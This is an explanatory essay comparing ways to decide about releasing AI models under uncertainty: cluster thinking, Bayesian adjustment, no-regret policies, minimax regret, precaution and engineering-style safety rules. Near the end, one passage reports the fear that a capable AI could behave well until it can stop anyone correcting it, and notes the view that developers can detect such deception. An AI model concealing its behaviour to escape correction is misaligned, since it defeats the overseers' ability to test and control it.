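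Cluster thinking limits the influence of an uncertain perspective, however large the numbers in it. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another counts no more than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising. Karnofsky calls a conclusion robust if it would probably survive more information and better analysis. By this standard, a precise figure can be less robust than a rough judgement.

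Karnofsky's first reason for preferring cluster thinking is that one mistake can ruin an estimate built on a chain of steps. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them), which has ten steps that Hanson considers 50% to 80% likely each. Multiplying these gives a probability between 0.1% and 11%. If Hanson missed a necessary step with a probability of one in 100,000, his answer is too high by a factor of 100,000. Karnofsky expects such mistakes mostly to make unusual actions look better than they are, because people overlook ways for a plan to fail. AI risk models can also leave out whole paths to catastrophe, so their estimates can be too high or too low.

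Karnofsky also considers a drunk person who has just calculated that jumping from a height has a high expected value. She shouldn't trust the calculation, and adjusting its inputs won't help much, because she would be guessing the adjustments with the same impaired judgement. A fixed limit on how much a strange argument can count protects her better. Developers with a strong commercial interest in a release have a milder form of the same problem. They can discount every favourable input and still choose discounts that leave the release looking worthwhile.

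Karnofsky thinks sequence thinking makes disagreements easier to locate, produces ideas that conventional wisdom would rule out, and leads to deeper understanding of a subject. He thinks the world needs more of it. He uses it to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice, unless the chain of reasoning is robust enough that it should settle the matter by itself, as in much of engineering.

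In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) gives an example of a chain of reasoning about AI risk, converting capability test results into estimates of bioterrorism risk with a simple model based on historical cases, expert judgement and comparisons with similar events. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports experts' warnings that noisy biological data, varying conditions and the unwritten skills of laboratory work make AI's contribution hard to measure. A cluster thinker would still want Righetti's estimate, but would give it less weight than if laboratories could measure that contribution well.

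### How the two can disagree about a release

Suppose the developer in the release example puts the chance of danger at 20%. Full release is then worth −12 units, staged release 4 and delay 0. An executive argues that full release would also help the company overtake a reckless rival. She thinks there is a one in 100,000 chance that this would prevent human extinction, and she values preventing extinction at 10 million units. Her argument adds 100 units to the value of full release, raising it to 88.

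A careful sequence thinker might cut the extra 100 units by 80% because the argument is speculative. Full release would still be worth 8, twice as much as staged release. If the executive also counted future generations and raised the stakes to a billion units, the developer would have to cut the extra value by more than 99.8% before staged release came out ahead again.

A cluster thinker might set the decision out like this, with invented limits on how much each perspective can count:

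| Perspective | Recommends | Most it can count |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value from the original table | Staged release | 3 |
| Outside testers found weak safeguards | Staged release | 3 |
| The company can widen access later but cannot undo a full release | Staged release | 2 |
| Overtaking the rival might prevent extinction | Full release | 1 |

Staged release wins by 8 to 1. Raising the stakes from 10 million units to a billion makes no difference. The executive could change the result by making her argument more robust, for example with evidence of the rival's plans and of how her company's lead would affect them.

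Cluster thinking would limit the weight of an argument for delay as strictly as it limits the executive's argument. For example, a colleague might say that any release has a one in 100,000 chance of causing extinction in a way nobody has thought of. In the single calculation, that subtracts 100 units from the value of both kinds of release and makes delay the best choice, even if the model passes every test.

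### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

Both arguments resemble Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands $5 and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginably large number of people if he doesn't get it. However unlikely his claim is, expected value favours paying him if the number of threatened victims is large enough.

Karnofsky's 2011 answer applies the adjustment formula. Suppose the claimed value of paying is *X*, measured in standard deviations of an ordinary action's value, and the error in that claim is also *X*. With a prior mean of 0, the adjusted value is *X*/(*X*² + 1), which is just under 1/*X* when *X* is large. If the claimed value is a million units, assigning a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless still leaves an expected value of 100 units. Under Karnofsky's formula, paying is worth about a millionth of a unit, and it would be worth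 even less if the threat were bigger.

GiveWell's follow-up post extends this to claims with more than one piece of support. For a single estimate *X* with an error of *X*, the adjusted value peaks at 0.5, when *X* is 1, and then falls. With *K* independent estimates that agree, the combined error is *X*/√*K* and the peak rises to √*K*/2, so the adjusted value can reach 1 with four estimates and 5 with a hundred. Karnofsky therefore recommends checking a promising charity from as many angles as possible instead of looking for the highest estimate. Estimates that share data and assumptions raise the peak much less than independent ones do.

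One reader of the follow-up post objected that the result depends on assuming that the error grows in proportion to the estimate. If the error stayed at 10, a claim of a million units would still be worth about 9,900 after adjustment, which would favor paying the mugger. Karnofsky thinks the assumption is reasonable for back-of-the-envelope estimates, where a claim of any size has about the same chance of being worth no more than average.

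Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, answers the mugger's argument without assigning a tiny probability to the claim. In this model, each perspective produces a range of values that a better-informed version of it might give. The mugger's claim is so vague that almost all values in its range are about equally plausible. Combining it with even a modestly informative perspective, such as "giving money to strangers is rarely a good idea", therefore gives almost the same result as using that perspective alone. Karnofsky would still pay $1 for a reliable 10 in *N* chance of saving *N* lives, however large *N* was.

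He also criticises a common way of arriving at enormous expected values. Someone who has no idea how likely a charity is to save 10⁵⁰ future lives may feel that it would be overconfident to assign a probability below one in a million. She then multiplies to get 10⁴⁴ expected lives and becomes nearly certain about what to do, even though she started with no idea of the probability.

Much of the argument about AI risk doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. In a reply to the 2011 post, Yudkowsky said he had told colleagues to stop using arguments from small probabilities of large impacts, and that he thought the probability of a very large impact from AI was high. Even a 1% risk of extinction is far larger than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging, and the median in the AI Impacts survey was 10%. Jones's $100 billion proposal doesn't depend on astronomical stakes either, so limiting the weight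 of fragile arguments would affect it mainly through the estimate of how effective safety research is.

### The prior and existential risk

Advocates of reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) reply that the adjustment defeats their case only if the prior nearly rules it out in advance. The normal prior does this because it assigns a probability of less than one in 10²³ to values more than ten standard deviations above the mean, so almost no realistic evidence could make such a value likely.

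Carl Shulman made this objection in a comment on the follow-up post. Under a normal prior, programmes as effective as vaccination or the eradication of smallpox would have been practically impossible, yet they happened. He also argued that a prior that rules out enormously valuable efforts implies that humanity is doomed, because if humanity has a reasonable chance of a long future, some efforts to protect it must be enormously valuable. That conclusion is absurd, since nobody should be able to learn that humanity is doomed from the typical results of charities.

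Yudkowsky objected to the example in which an estimate of 10 with an error of 1 becomes 5. The estimate is about seven standard deviations from what the prior predicts, a gap that should occur less than once in a trillion cases. Someone who sees such a gap should suspect that the prior or the stated error is wrong, rather than settle on a value halfway between the prior's mean and the estimate, which neither supports.

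Changing the shape of the prior shows how much these objections matter. The Cauchy distribution is also bell-shaped but gives much more probability to extreme values. This table compares a normal prior with a Cauchy prior that is centred on 0 and has half its probability between −1 and 1.

| Estimate | Adjusted value, normal prior | Adjusted value, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10, with an error of 1 | 5 | 9.8 |
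| 10, with an error of 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The Cauchy prior barely reduces a good estimate, so the critics are right that the normal prior is too sceptical about well-supported claims of high value. But the Cauchy prior still reduces the fragile estimate by more than 90%, as Karnofsky expected.

The tail of the prior matters more in Pascal's mugging. With the Cauchy prior, the adjusted value of a claim of size *X* with an error of *X* levels off just below 1 as *X* grows. This is a borderline case, because the chance of a value above *X* falls about as fast as *X* rises. If that chance fell only as fast as the square root of *X* rises, the adjusted value would grow without limit, and the mugger could succeed by making a large enough claim. Nobody has data that could show which tail is right for actions that affect all of humanity.

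Even a sceptical prior may not be decisive. Suppose a safety programme has a one in a million chance of doing 100 times as much good as the best alternative, and otherwise does nothing. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 would raise that chance to about 1%, making the programme roughly as good as the alternative in expectation. That is very strong evidence, but most of the million programmes in the comparison have no serious argument behind them, so finding a serious argument for this one may already provide much of the evidence needed.

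Karnofsky answers Shulman's historical examples by saying that his prior describes the expected value a well-informed person would assign to an action in advance, not how the action turns out. For example, a naive investor may make enormous gains on several of his 100 purchases, although each was a bad bet when he made it. This reply works better against lucky successes than against vaccination, because people could measure vaccination's effectiveness before they paid to expand it.

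He also says he never meant to rule out work on existential risk, which he has long considered promising. He accepts "take precautions against the most threatening risks" as a good rule that doesn't need a precise estimate, and thinks that getting to know the people and issues involved can make the case for a long shot robust enough to fund it. So he and his critics mostly disagree about whether a rough calculation with enormous stakes is enough to decide what to fund.

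### Whether the adjustment only moves the guesswork

The writer David Chapman calls a solution a "wrong-way reduction" when it replaces a hard problem with a harder one, usually by requiring something that people don't have. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), written by a former analyst who worked on GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness models, applies the term to Bayesian adjustment. The adjustment needs a prior, and a well-grounded prior needs records of past estimates and their outcomes. Philanthropists rarely have such records, and developers deciding about a new kind of AI system have even fewer.

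The analyst argues that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution", so a decision-maker who invents a prior has only moved the guess into the prior, where it looks more scientific. He applies this to Karnofsky's intuitive prior too, arguing that anyone who could describe such a prior could put it into the formula. If Karnofsky can't, he is using ordinary critical judgement and should not call it Bayesian.

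The criticism is fair when the result depends on an invented prior. In the release example, the outcome depended on the figures of 4 for past releases and 2 for their spread, and a developer who wanted full release could have chosen different ones. But refusing to adjust has the same weakness, because taking an estimate at face value is equivalent to using a prior so wide that every value is about equally plausible, and few people believe that about anything they have experience of.

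Sometimes the prior can come from the options themselves. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one from a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the prior from a group of comparable cases. Suppose the estimates for 50 research grants have a standard deviation of 5, and repeat assessments show that their errors have a standard deviation of 4. Variances add, so the true values have a variance of 25 − 16 = 9. An estimate 10 units above the average should therefore shrink to 10 × 9/25 = 3.6 units above it. A funder with many similar grants could do this, but a company releasing its first model of a new kind would have no comparable cases to use.

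GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* says that GiveWell mostly deals with the optimizer's curse by adjusting key inputs sceptically, though not always consistently, and that it plans to make sensitivity checks more routine. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* argues for an explicit adjustment instead, and finds that a low prior could mean giving less money to New Incentives, one of GiveWell's top charities. The calculation assumes normal distributions for convenience, which the essay acknowledges are probably wrong.

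The former analyst advises using several models, consulting experts who think differently, and favouring projects whose results arrive quickly enough to test the models. This is close to cluster thinking without the mathematics, so he and Karnofsky disagree more about whether a formula can justify this approach than about how to make decisions.

### Who sets the limits

Cluster thinking has no agreed rule for how much an uncertain argument may count. In the release example, the executive's argument had a limit of 1. With a limit of 10, full release would have won by 10 to 8, and Karnofsky's essay does not show that 10 is wrong.

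Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, raised a related problem in the comments on the GiveWell essay. Suppose an action would be weird, rude and against company policy, but someone can imagine a way for it to affect a nuclear meltdown. Beckstead wants a method that allows the meltdown argument to be decisive even if it is the least certain one. Karnofsky replied that certainty limits an argument's weight but doesn't determine it. A very uncertain argument can count a little, a moderately certain one can count a lot if the stakes are high, and a highly certain one can be overwhelming. This covers the case where engineers consider a meltdown plausible, though someone still has to judge whether the argument is "very" or "moderately" uncertain.

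Karnofsky's more formal 2014 version replaces that judgement with a calculation that weights each perspective by the inverse of its variance. Beckstead tested it with two models of an action's value, one giving 1,000 with an error of 10 and the other giving 10,000 with an error of 100. The combined answer is 1,089, which is practically impossible according to the second model. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that when two models with such small errors disagree this much, one of them is probably badly wrong, and the decision-maker should find out which. Karnofsky defended the answer, arguing that the first estimate is far more certain. He agreed, however, that the formal version illustrates his thinking and is poorly suited to real decisions.

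Cotton-Barratt also objected that the result can depend on how people divide up the arguments. If a decision-maker includes both a model and a slight variant of it, that line of thought counts nearly twice, although she has learned almost nothing new. Karnofsky accepts that the method should account for such overlap. Doing so requires the same judgements about independence as multiplying likelihood ratios.

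People can also use cluster thinking to avoid changing their minds. A developer with ten reasons for releasing a model can lose an argument about one of them and fall back on the other nine. Karnofsky admits that this is often hard to distinguish from sincerely weighing many considerations, and that critics can catch it more easily when the reasoning is a single explicit calculation. A developer could reduce the problem by writing down the perspectives and their limits before anyone knows which option they will favour.

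Robert Wiblin, another commenter, suspects that cluster thinking makes mistakes less often, but that its mistakes come when the stakes are highest, so it could still do worse on average. This may be the most serious objection for decisions about catastrophe. He imagined a charity that promotes space colonisation and already has the highest possible score for impact when astronomers discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than they thought. The charity's score can't rise, so the decision stays the same.

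Karnofsky disagrees, because he thinks the arguments a limit affects are usually wrong about how high the stakes are. He thinks some people should explore problems that seem enormous and strengthen the case for them until it deserves more weight. This works when there is time to gather evidence before acting. But if a developer faces a fragile argument that its next model could cause an irreversible disaster, the evidence that would raise the limit may come only after the release.

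## The case for policies that do not rest on a probability of catastrophe

Karnofsky would give less weight to a shaky estimate of catastrophe but would still use it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, want governments to stop relying on such estimates. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody can justify a particular probability of human extinction from AI well enough to base a law on it. They don't object to forecasting as research, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers.

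### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject the estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor think there is no reference class (a set of similar past cases, such as the accident records car insurers use) for extinction from AI. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and most of the uncertainty is about those two questions.

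A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that threatened civilisation, but they can estimate how often large impacts occur by extrapolating from the thousands of small ones they have observed. They also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI, because the outcome depends on technical progress and on how people govern the technology. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and it does not help estimate whether people would lose control of AI.

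Without records or a theory, forecasters must rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade each other. The middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median for the skilled forecasters was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the participants' written explanations were mostly speculation, for example about whether an AI might look for resources in space instead of on Earth.

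Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a forecaster's record can justify a number she can't explain. Skill at predicting elections, they argue, may not carry over to an event unlike anything she has predicted before. They also doubt that a record can show whether someone exaggerates rare events. In their example, one forecaster always reports the true probability, and another does the same except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of a better score, each would need to make about 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic score or about a trillion under the Brier score, two standard scoring rules.

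Those numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and chance differences between the questions outweigh the difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic score. A test that used only rare events would need even fewer. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, her estimates were probably too high, because correct ones would produce that result only about one time in 20. A forecaster's record can therefore reveal exaggeration, but it can't show that skill with other rare events carries over to AI, so the lack of comparable cases is a more serious problem than the scoring.

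Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They also doubt that people communicate much by stating such numbers. For example, Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They would use that label only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

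Their last objection concerns legitimacy. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on openly releasing AI models would heavily burden the people and companies that use them, and a government would owe them a better explanation than a forecaster's intuition.

### Replies from forecasters and other critics

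Defenders of forecasting and supporters of the single calculation both reply that leaving out the probability only hides the judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that are helpful "even if the risk is negligible", but they do not say how small a risk must be to count as negligible.

People have also forecast some one-off events well. On the website Metaculus, the combined forecast for a Russian invasion of Ukraine was 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% about two weeks before the invasion, when some commentators still said it would not happen. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works in geopolitics, where forecasters can learn from many resolved questions.

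Probabilities can also show what should change someone's mind. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of extinction at 10% and an optimist puts it at one in a million. Both consider how their estimates would change if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. If the pessimist already gives such an attack an 80% chance, seeing one should raise her estimate to at most 12.5% (10% divided by 80%). If the optimist gives it a 1% chance, his estimate could rise by up to a hundredfold. A government could use this comparison to decide which events to watch for without trusting either original estimate.

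A more damaging reply is that ignorance of the risk also undercuts confidence in leaving AI unrestricted. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know whether a restriction would raise or lower it. And if policies should be helpful when the risk is negligible, they should also be helpful when it is high. In the release example, someone who considered only the case of no danger would reject a rule requiring staged release, because it loses 3 units when full release is worth 10 and staged release 7. At a 10% chance of danger, the same rule gains 6.5 units, because full release is worth −1 and staged release 5.5.

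Narayanan and Kapoor say the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom. This view is about legitimate government, so it doesn't depend on the risk being low. But releasing a model can also impose risks on people who never agreed to them, and who could reasonably reject the belief that the model is safe. The principle explains why a government needs a good justification for a ban, but not why a developer needs a weaker one for a release that could harm everyone else.

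### Policies that help at any level of risk

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They see AI as a transformative technology that will spread slowly, like electricity, and they expect to keep disagreeing with people who fear an uncontrollable superintelligence. They doubt that compromise will work, because protecting against one danger can make another worse. Governments can monitor powerful AI more easily if only a few companies have it, but this also concentrates power, and a flaw in one widely used model could affect everything built on it.

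Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "no regret" policies, which remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Governments could fund research on AI risks, build early warning systems, require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and hire more technical experts. Many of these policies would also produce evidence about the risk, so a government could adopt them first and reconsider restrictions later.

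They also support open model releases and competition between several regulators, but admit that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. This recommendation does not meet their own standard of robustness, since it could be harmful if they are wrong about superintelligence. A government that follows it is acting as if they are unlikely enough to be wrong that the risk is acceptable.

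Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals aim at resilience, which means making shocks less likely to cause harm and limiting the harm they do cause. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening would help against bioterrorists whether or not they used AI, and would still help if someone stole or copied a powerful model. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on access are more brittle because they fail once a dangerous model gets out.

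The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) explains when precaution would be acceptable. It argues that a policy needs more justification if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts companies for what other people might do with their products, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. An emergency order banning a model before anyone had misused it would do all three. The paper considers government testing of models before release a much milder measure, and argues that it could give defenders time to prepare.

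Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adversaries can match the best models within months, so a ban would mostly give defenders a few months to prepare. That time could still be valuable if hospitals and power companies used it to fix their systems, though they concede that the US government has been poor at funding this kind of work. A society can recover from a cyberattack or an epidemic but not from extinction, so only measures that stop a shock from getting that far can help against extinction. Their list of policies does not address this limit of resilience.

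Narayanan and Kapoor haven't abandoned the original argument. *At a glance*, an index of their writing, still lists the 2024 essay as foundational. In Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan calls existential threats a valid thing to worry about, but expects AI's effects to take decades. That expectation matters a great deal to their case, because governments need time to build resilience.

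"No regret" policies also leave open how much to spend. Almost everyone might agree that a government should fund research on AI risks, but someone still has to choose between $100 million and Jones's $100 billion. And better incident reporting won't settle whether a developer should release a finished model.

### Choosing by regret

Minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, is a rule for choosing without probabilities. The regret of an option is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

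In the release example, the best option is full release if the model is safe (a payoff of 10) and delay if it is dangerous (a payoff of 0). An option's regret in each case is the best payoff for that case minus its own payoff.

| Option | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Staged release | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Delay | 10 | 0 | 10 |

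Staged release has the smallest maximum regret, so the developer should choose it. A more cautious rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that is delay, which never leads to a loss, and it would still be delay if the benefits of a safe release were a thousand times larger. Minimax regret is less extreme because it counts missed benefits as well as losses.

### Robust decision making

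Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making for problems where people can't agree on a forecast. Water agencies in the western United States have used it to plan for droughts. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) contrasts the method with the usual "predict-then-act" approach, in which planners choose a forecast and then look for the best response to it. When the forecast is in doubt, planners may argue about it without acting, or act on it and fail when events turn out differently.

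An analysis usually runs as follows:

1. List the options, the uncertainties, and the results that matter.
2. Use a computer model to generate hundreds or thousands of futures by combining different values of the uncertainties.
3. Calculate how each option does in every future, often by its regret.
4. Find the conditions under which each option fails.
5. Revise the options to deal with those conditions, and test them again.

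A small version of the release example has only five possible futures, which depend on whether the model is dangerous, whether the safeguards on a staged release hold, and whether a rival would release a similar model during a delay. If the model is dangerous, a staged release loses 8 units when the safeguards hold and 30 when they fail, while delay loses 20 if the rival releases its model. The table shows each payoff with its regret in brackets.

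| Future | Full release | Staged release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10 (0) | 7 (3) | 0 (10) |
| Dangerous, safeguards hold, no rival | −100 (100) | −8 (8) | 0 (0) |
| Dangerous, safeguards hold, rival releases | −100 (92) | −8 (0) | −20 (12) |
| Dangerous, safeguards fail, no rival | −100 (100) | −30 (30) | 0 (0) |
| Dangerous, safeguards fail, rival releases | −100 (80) | −30 (10) | −20 (0) |

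Suppose the developer counts any regret above 10 as a failure. Full release fails whenever the model is dangerous. Staged release fails only if the model is dangerous, the safeguards fail and no rival would have released a dangerous model. Delay fails only if the model is dangerous, the safeguards would have held and a rival releases a dangerous model.

The developer can now look for an option that avoids these failures. It could add to the staged release a system that cuts off access at the first sign of harm. Suppose this system lowers the value of the release by 1 unit in every future and limits the damage from failed safeguards to 9 units. Staged release with the cut-off is then worth 6 if the model is safe, −9 if it is dangerous and the safeguards hold, and −10 if they fail. Its largest regret is 10, compared with 12 for delay and 30 for the original staged release. In this example,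 the analysis is useful mainly because it suggests a better option.

Mengesha suggests a way for organisations to plan together without agreeing on the risk. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans for particular emergencies with a public registry. The registry could then find gaps and conflicts before a crisis. For example, it might find that two companies each expected the other to warn the government about a stolen model. Nobody has tested the proposal, and companies may resist commitments that limit how they can respond later.

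### How probabilities come back in

These methods still depend on judgements about what is likely. Suppose the original release example included another possible future, in which thieves steal the model during a staged release and cause a loss of 50 units that delay would have avoided. Staged release would then have a maximum regret of 50, so minimax regret would favour delay even if the chance of theft were one in a billion. If the model is otherwise safe, expected value would favour delay over staged release only if the chance of theft were above about 12%. A developer who leaves out the theft as too far-fetched is judging its probability.

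The payoffs can also depend on unstated probabilities. A staged release of a dangerous model could go wrong in many ways, some much worse than others, so the single figure of −8 is probably an average, which requires probabilities to calculate. If the figure were −11, delay would have the smaller maximum regret.

Removing an option that nobody was going to choose can also change which option minimax regret selects. If the developer rules out full release, the best payoff with a safe model falls from 10 to 7. Delay's largest regret then falls to 7, while staged release's stays at 8, so the rule selects delay instead of staged release. An executive could therefore adjust the list of options to get a particular answer.

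The number of computer-generated futures in which an option fails depends on how the analyst chose the futures, just as the 65.1% in Jones's simulations depended on the ranges he gave his inputs. If an option fails in 50 of 1,000 futures, readers may wrongly take this as a 5% chance of failure.

Analysts can reduce this problem by bringing in probabilities openly at the end. In the five-future example, staged release with the cut-off has a higher expected value than delay as long as the probability that the model is dangerous and no rival would release one is below 37.5%. The developer still has to judge whether the probability is below that threshold, but this is much easier than estimating the danger precisely. A supporter of the single expected-value calculation could accept all of this as a good sensitivity analysis.

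### Precaution and irreversible harm

The precautionary principle gives extra weight to serious harms when the evidence about them is incomplete. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. A stricter version forbids an activity that might cause a catastrophe until someone shows that it is safe.

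The stricter version cannot guide a choice when every option might lead to catastrophe. If a developer delays, a reckless rival may release first, and if a government bans open models, everyone may end up depending on a few companies whose models share a flaw. If a remote possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid an action, the rule forbids both releasing and delaying. The milder version avoids this problem, but someone has to judge which measures are cost-effective, and this usually requires a rough idea of how likely the harm is.

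Irreversibility gives a more precise reason for caution. A company can widen a staged release later, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Suppose the developer begins with a staged release, learns halfway through the period whether the model is dangerous, and moves to full release if it is safe. With a safe model, it gets half the value of a staged release and half the value of a full one, or 3.5 + 5 = 8.5. With a dangerous model, it loses 8 as before and never moves to full release. With *p* for the probability of danger, the comparison is:

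- Full release now: 10 − 110*p*
- Staged release, then full release if safe: 8.5 − 16.5*p*

Staged release is better when *p* is above about 1.6%. Without the option to widen access later, it would be better only above 3.2%, twice that threshold.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which a new technology makes industries more productive but might cause a disaster, and industries that have adopted it may be unable to switch back afterwards. In this model, society becomes more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster, so the best policy is to adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. If the damage would be large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies that don't bear all of the damage adopt it too quickly.

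Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports a general policy of starting slowly, but the right speed still depends on the prior probability of disaster, the damage it would cause and how quickly people learn.

Starting slowly helps only if a small release would reveal the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it usually would, because organisations test a system on less important tasks before trusting it with more important ones. People who fear superintelligence think a capable enough system could behave well until it had the power to stop anyone correcting it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and think developers will have the advantage because they can inspect the system and use other AI to detect deception. If they are wrong, a trial without incidents is weak evidence of safety, and the calculation above overstates the value of waiting to learn.

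Delay and regulation can also do lasting harm. People may die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that controls on AI would permanently expand government power over what people can build and publish. But one of their examples is the US government's restrictions on encryption software, which it eventually rolled back after court rulings and executive action. Such restrictions are harmful, but easier to reverse than the publication of a dangerous model.

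### Planning across scenarios

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* applies this kind of thinking to when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive, not to how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. AGI here means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models wrote most of the text under the direction of RAND researchers, who checked the claims and citations. The report synthesizes other people's work and contains no new experiments.

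RAND recommends using forecasts to choose scenarios to prepare for, instead of looking for the best response to a single predicted date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would have serious consequences. RAND also wants forecasters to estimate how events would change under different policies. A forecast that an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a government judge whether a new law would make it less likely.

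RAND separates investments that make sense under any timeline from policies that depend on when AGI arrives. Technical expertise in government, independent testing of AI systems and international forums would be useful whether AGI arrived in 2030 or 2050. Imposing strict safety requirements soon makes sense mainly if AGI is close, while waiting to see how jobs change makes sense mainly if it is far off. RAND wants governments to state their assumptions about timing and reconsider these policies as evidence arrives.

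The timing of a response should also depend on the problem. RAND thinks security measures should respond to what models can do in tests, before companies release them, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. It reasons that being unprepared for a dangerous capability would be far worse than building testing facilities too early. RAND acknowledges that people could use this argument from regret to justify almost any amount of precaution. Premature regulation can also favour large companies over small ones and discourage research, although these harms are harder to see. Governments can wait for evidence of lost jobs before paying for most retraining, but they need to set up the programmes in advance.

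RAND's advice on when to change course is less consistent. In its summary, RAND calls for concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. Later it warns against letting such indicators set off a response automatically, since AI has already passed many milestones without much change in policy. A government could follow both recommendations by committing to a formal review when a trigger occurs, without deciding the outcome in advance. But officials who don't want to act could then hold the review and do nothing.

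Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within a few years. RAND accepts that many of the preparations it recommends might not be ready by then, and says governments should start immediately on those they can finish quickly.

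## Using risk models alongside fixed safety rules

Engineers who design reactors and aircraft estimate how likely a disaster is, but they also follow rules that apply however low the estimate is. For example, no single broken part may bring an aircraft down. People who want to manage AI in the same way would use a risk estimate as one input to a decision and keep some rules that no estimate can override. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, they want companies and regulators to keep estimating the probability of catastrophe, because making an estimate can reveal dangers that the rules don't cover.

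### Rules and estimates in nuclear power and aviation

Until the 1970s, US regulators relied almost entirely on rules to approve nuclear reactors. Designers had to show that a plant would survive a fixed list of accidents, including the sudden break of its largest cooling pipe, even if a safety component failed at the same time. They put several barriers between the fuel and the public: metal tubes around the fuel, a sealed steel cooling circuit and a containment building. They also gave each barrier a safety margin, so it could withstand more heat or pressure than the worst accident on the list would produce.

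The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than large pipe breaks did. Four years later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The study had identified the right kind of accident, but the containment building, which the rules required regardless of the estimated risk, kept nearly all of the radioactive material inside.

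The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now uses risk estimates alongside fixed safety rules. Since 1998, its guidance has let a plant use a risk estimate to justify a change, such as testing a pump less often. The plant must still comply with existing regulations, keep its layers of defence and safety margins, and monitor the results, so it can't remove a barrier just because the estimated risk is low. The guidance also normally rules out any change that would raise the yearly chance of core damage by more than one in 100,000.

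Aviation has the best-known numerical limit. Under 1988 guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must happen less than once per billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues convert this to one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. The limit applies to each type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. Regulators started from a record of about one serious accident per million hours, with a tenth of these accidents due to faults in the aircraft's systems. They divided that tenth among an assumed 100 types of catastrophic failure.

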